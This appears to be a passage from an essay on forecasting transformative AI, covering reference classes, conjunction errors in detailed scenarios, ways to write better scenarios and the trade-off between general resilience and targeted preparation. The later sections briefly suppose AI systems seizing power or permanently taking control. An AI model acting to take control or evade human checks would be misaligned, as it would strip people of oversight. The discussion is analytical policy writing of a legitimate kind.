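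A forecaster can use both classes, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one. Suppose they put the chance of a transformed economy by 2040 at 5% if AI is one more technology and 60% if it is a source of new technologies. If they find the two views equally plausible, their overall forecast should be about 33%. If they are 90% sure that AI is one more technology, it should still be 10.5%, and more than half of that comes from the view they think is probably wrong.

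The choice also affects how much we can learn from the old grades. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a ten-year forecast would cover as much change as a hundred-year forecast used to. Fye and colleagues found that long-range forecasts succeeded much less often than shorter ones, and hardly any of the graded forecasts were for a century ahead. So if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, forecasters should expect to do worse than the record suggests, including those who forecast an intelligence explosion.

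### Rejecting a scenario because it sounds weird

Many people reject scenarios of transformative AI because they sound weird, without looking for a flaw in them. This weirdness heuristic is a version of the habit that Yudkowsky criticised in 2007. A related rule, common among people who bet on prediction markets, is that "nothing ever happens". It works very well for most questions. But suppose a great upheaval has a 2% chance of starting in any given year. Someone who predicts each January that it won't start that year will be right in 98% of years, yet there is a 64% chance that it starts within fifty years. Being right almost every year therefore doesn't justify ignoring the risk over a lifetime.

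People also dismiss AI scenarios because they resemble science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, though he wrongly had them burn for days instead of exploding all at once. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, he could have remembered the novel and laughed at the letter, but he set up a committee. This one success doesn't show that science fiction is usually right. Farrell and Shalizi may well be right about where the idea of superintelligence came from, but an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true.

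A better test is to ask why a scenario seems weird. Some scenarios conflict with well-established physics, which is a strong but not conclusive objection. Others require something to happen much faster than it ever has, such as factories doubling every few months. That is a reason for doubt, and the forecaster should have to explain what removes the old limits. Scenarios that conflict only with what people are used to, as a conversation with a computer did in 1990, give hardly any reason for doubt.

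### Trusting a scenario because it is vivid

The opposite mistake is to believe a scenario because it is detailed and easy to picture. Every extra detail is another way for the scenario to be wrong. If the details are independent, the chance that all of them are true is the product of their separate chances.

| Number of details | Each 80% likely | Each 90% likely | Each 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
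| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |

Readers often find a scenario more likely when it contains more detail, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

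The details of a good scenario are seldom independent, so the whole scenario is more likely than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI progress stays fast. If it does, each of ten details is 95% likely, and if it doesn't, each is only 20% likely. Each detail is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all ten are true is 48%, compared with 11% if they were independent. That chance could never exceed 80%, because a scenario can't be more likely than its least likely detail.

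A scenario can also be useful when it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten independent details, each 80% likely, a reader should expect eight to come true, and the chance of at least seven is 88%. *AI 2027* has roughly fit this pattern so far. It got many details right, but its timeline has been somewhat too fast. It is a mistake to plan as if the whole sequence will happen, for example by preparing only for the month and company the scenario names.

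### Too specific and too ordinary at once

A writer can easily make a scenario both too specific and too ordinary by choosing the most likely outcome at every step.

Suppose 20 strange developments are possible in the next decade, each with an independent 10% chance. Each one probably won't happen, so a careful writer leaves it out. The resulting story, with none of the 20, is far more likely than any other single story, but it has only a 12% chance of being right. On average, two of the developments will happen, yet any story that names two specific ones and rules out the other 18 has only a 0.15% chance.

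This explains how Kokotajlo could foresee so much by always predicting the obvious next step, and still miss how people's posts about chatbots would affect later models. His method is good for finding the most likely path, but a reader who has only that path will tend to expect a world in which AI has improved on schedule and nothing else has changed.

### What a scenario writer can do

The simplest improvement is to give each scenario a probability and reserve an explicit share for outcomes that nobody has listed. A writer with three scenarios might give them 40%, 25% and 15%, and leave 20% for everything else. Under the logarithmic score, someone who reserves 20% instead of 1% gets a penalty about 0.21 larger when a listed scenario comes true and about 3.0 smaller when none does. Reserving 20% is therefore the better choice if unlisted outcomes happen more than about 7% of the time. Nobody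 knows the true figure for AI, and it can't be estimated with the methods for counting unseen species, but it could easily be higher than 7%.

The writer should also separate trends in AI's abilities from how people will use it and how that will affect society, because forecasters have done worse on effects. For example, a writer describing mass unemployment by 2031 might give a 90% chance that AI can do most routine office work by then, a 60% chance that most large firms use it that way if it can, and a 30% chance that unemployment passes 10% if they do. Together, these give the scenario a chance of about 16%. If unemployment stays low, readers can later see which step didn't happen. If the writer gives only the final prediction, readers can't check the steps and may mistake confidence about the technology for confidence about jobs.

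To avoid the most-likely-path problem, a writer can list plausible changes, give each a probability, and have a computer draw a random combination. The draw might pair a breakthrough in robotics with a war that cuts off the supply of chips. Most combinations will never happen, but working through a few shows how changes affect each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two examples. Putting all advanced AI development into one project might reduce dangerous competition, but it would concentrate power. Giving legal rights to AI systems might make them less inclined to seize power, but it could rule out some methods of controlling them. A writer who covers each issue in a separate scenario will miss both problems.

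A scenario is more useful if it names early signs that it is coming true. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people won't notice an intelligence explosion if each step is small, so they suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models improve. A sign is informative if it is much more likely under one view than the other. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance, and a sign has a 60% chance of appearing if one is coming and a 20% chance if not. Seeing the sign should raise the estimate to about 56%. Another famous proof would hardly change the estimate, since both sides now expect more of them.

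Planners also need to test policies against surprises they don't know in advance. A government could ask an outside group to write a dozen surprises and seal them in separate envelopes. After committing to a plan, the government would open one envelope at random and see how well the plan works. The particular surprise matters less than the weaknesses it reveals, such as an agency that can't hire anyone for six months. Planners could also rehearse a familiar crisis with a tenth of the usual time. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

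Planners can also work backwards from a future they want. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill described starting from a future with advanced AI that people would feel very good about, then asking how they might fail to reach it. Planners can find a danger this way without forecasting its cause. For example, anyone who wants power to remain widely shared can look for points at which a small group could take control, whichever technology it might use.

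### General resilience and known dangers

If nobody foresees many of the important developments, it makes sense to prepare in ways that don't depend on predicting them. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society can't rely on making every model safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that their own list of challenges leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them". They likewise favour measures that improve many kinds of decisions, such as letting civil servants use the best AI models and hiring more people with technical skills.

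The objection to general preparation is that it can become an excuse for neglecting known dangers. Stopping an engineered virus takes specific measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment, installing ultraviolet lights that kill germs indoors, and monitoring for new pathogens. Better hiring in government is no substitute for these. Resilience also relies on being able to recover, which isn't possible if AI systems take control permanently or a disaster kills everyone. Some specific measures only work if they are taken early. Rival countries might agree now to share the benefits of advanced AI, while none of them knows who will get it first, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

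How to divide effort between targeted and general programmes depends partly on how much of the danger is still unknown. If known dangers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a targeted programme that halves that chance would remove 5 percentage points of risk. A general programme that costs the same might reduce every danger, known or unknown, by a fifth. It would remove 4 points if unknown dangers add another 10 points of risk, and 6 if they add 20. The two programmes are equally good if unknown dangers add 15 points.

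The recent history of AI gives some support to the targeted side. Someone had described each of the striking developments in the previous section before it happened. If future dangers follow this pattern, people have already named many of them and have mostly failed to take them seriously enough. But that section covered only a few developments, all of which already had names, and none of them came from the kind of rapid technological change that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

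These writers all recommend more than one kind of preparation. Kapoor and colleagues keep work on making AI systems safe in their portfolio, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want targeted measures that would be useful in many possible futures. Protective equipment, for instance, works against any airborne disease, including ones nobody has foreseen. Countries could also sign agreements that take effect only if a forecast starts to come true. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries would give up almost nothing if that never happened.
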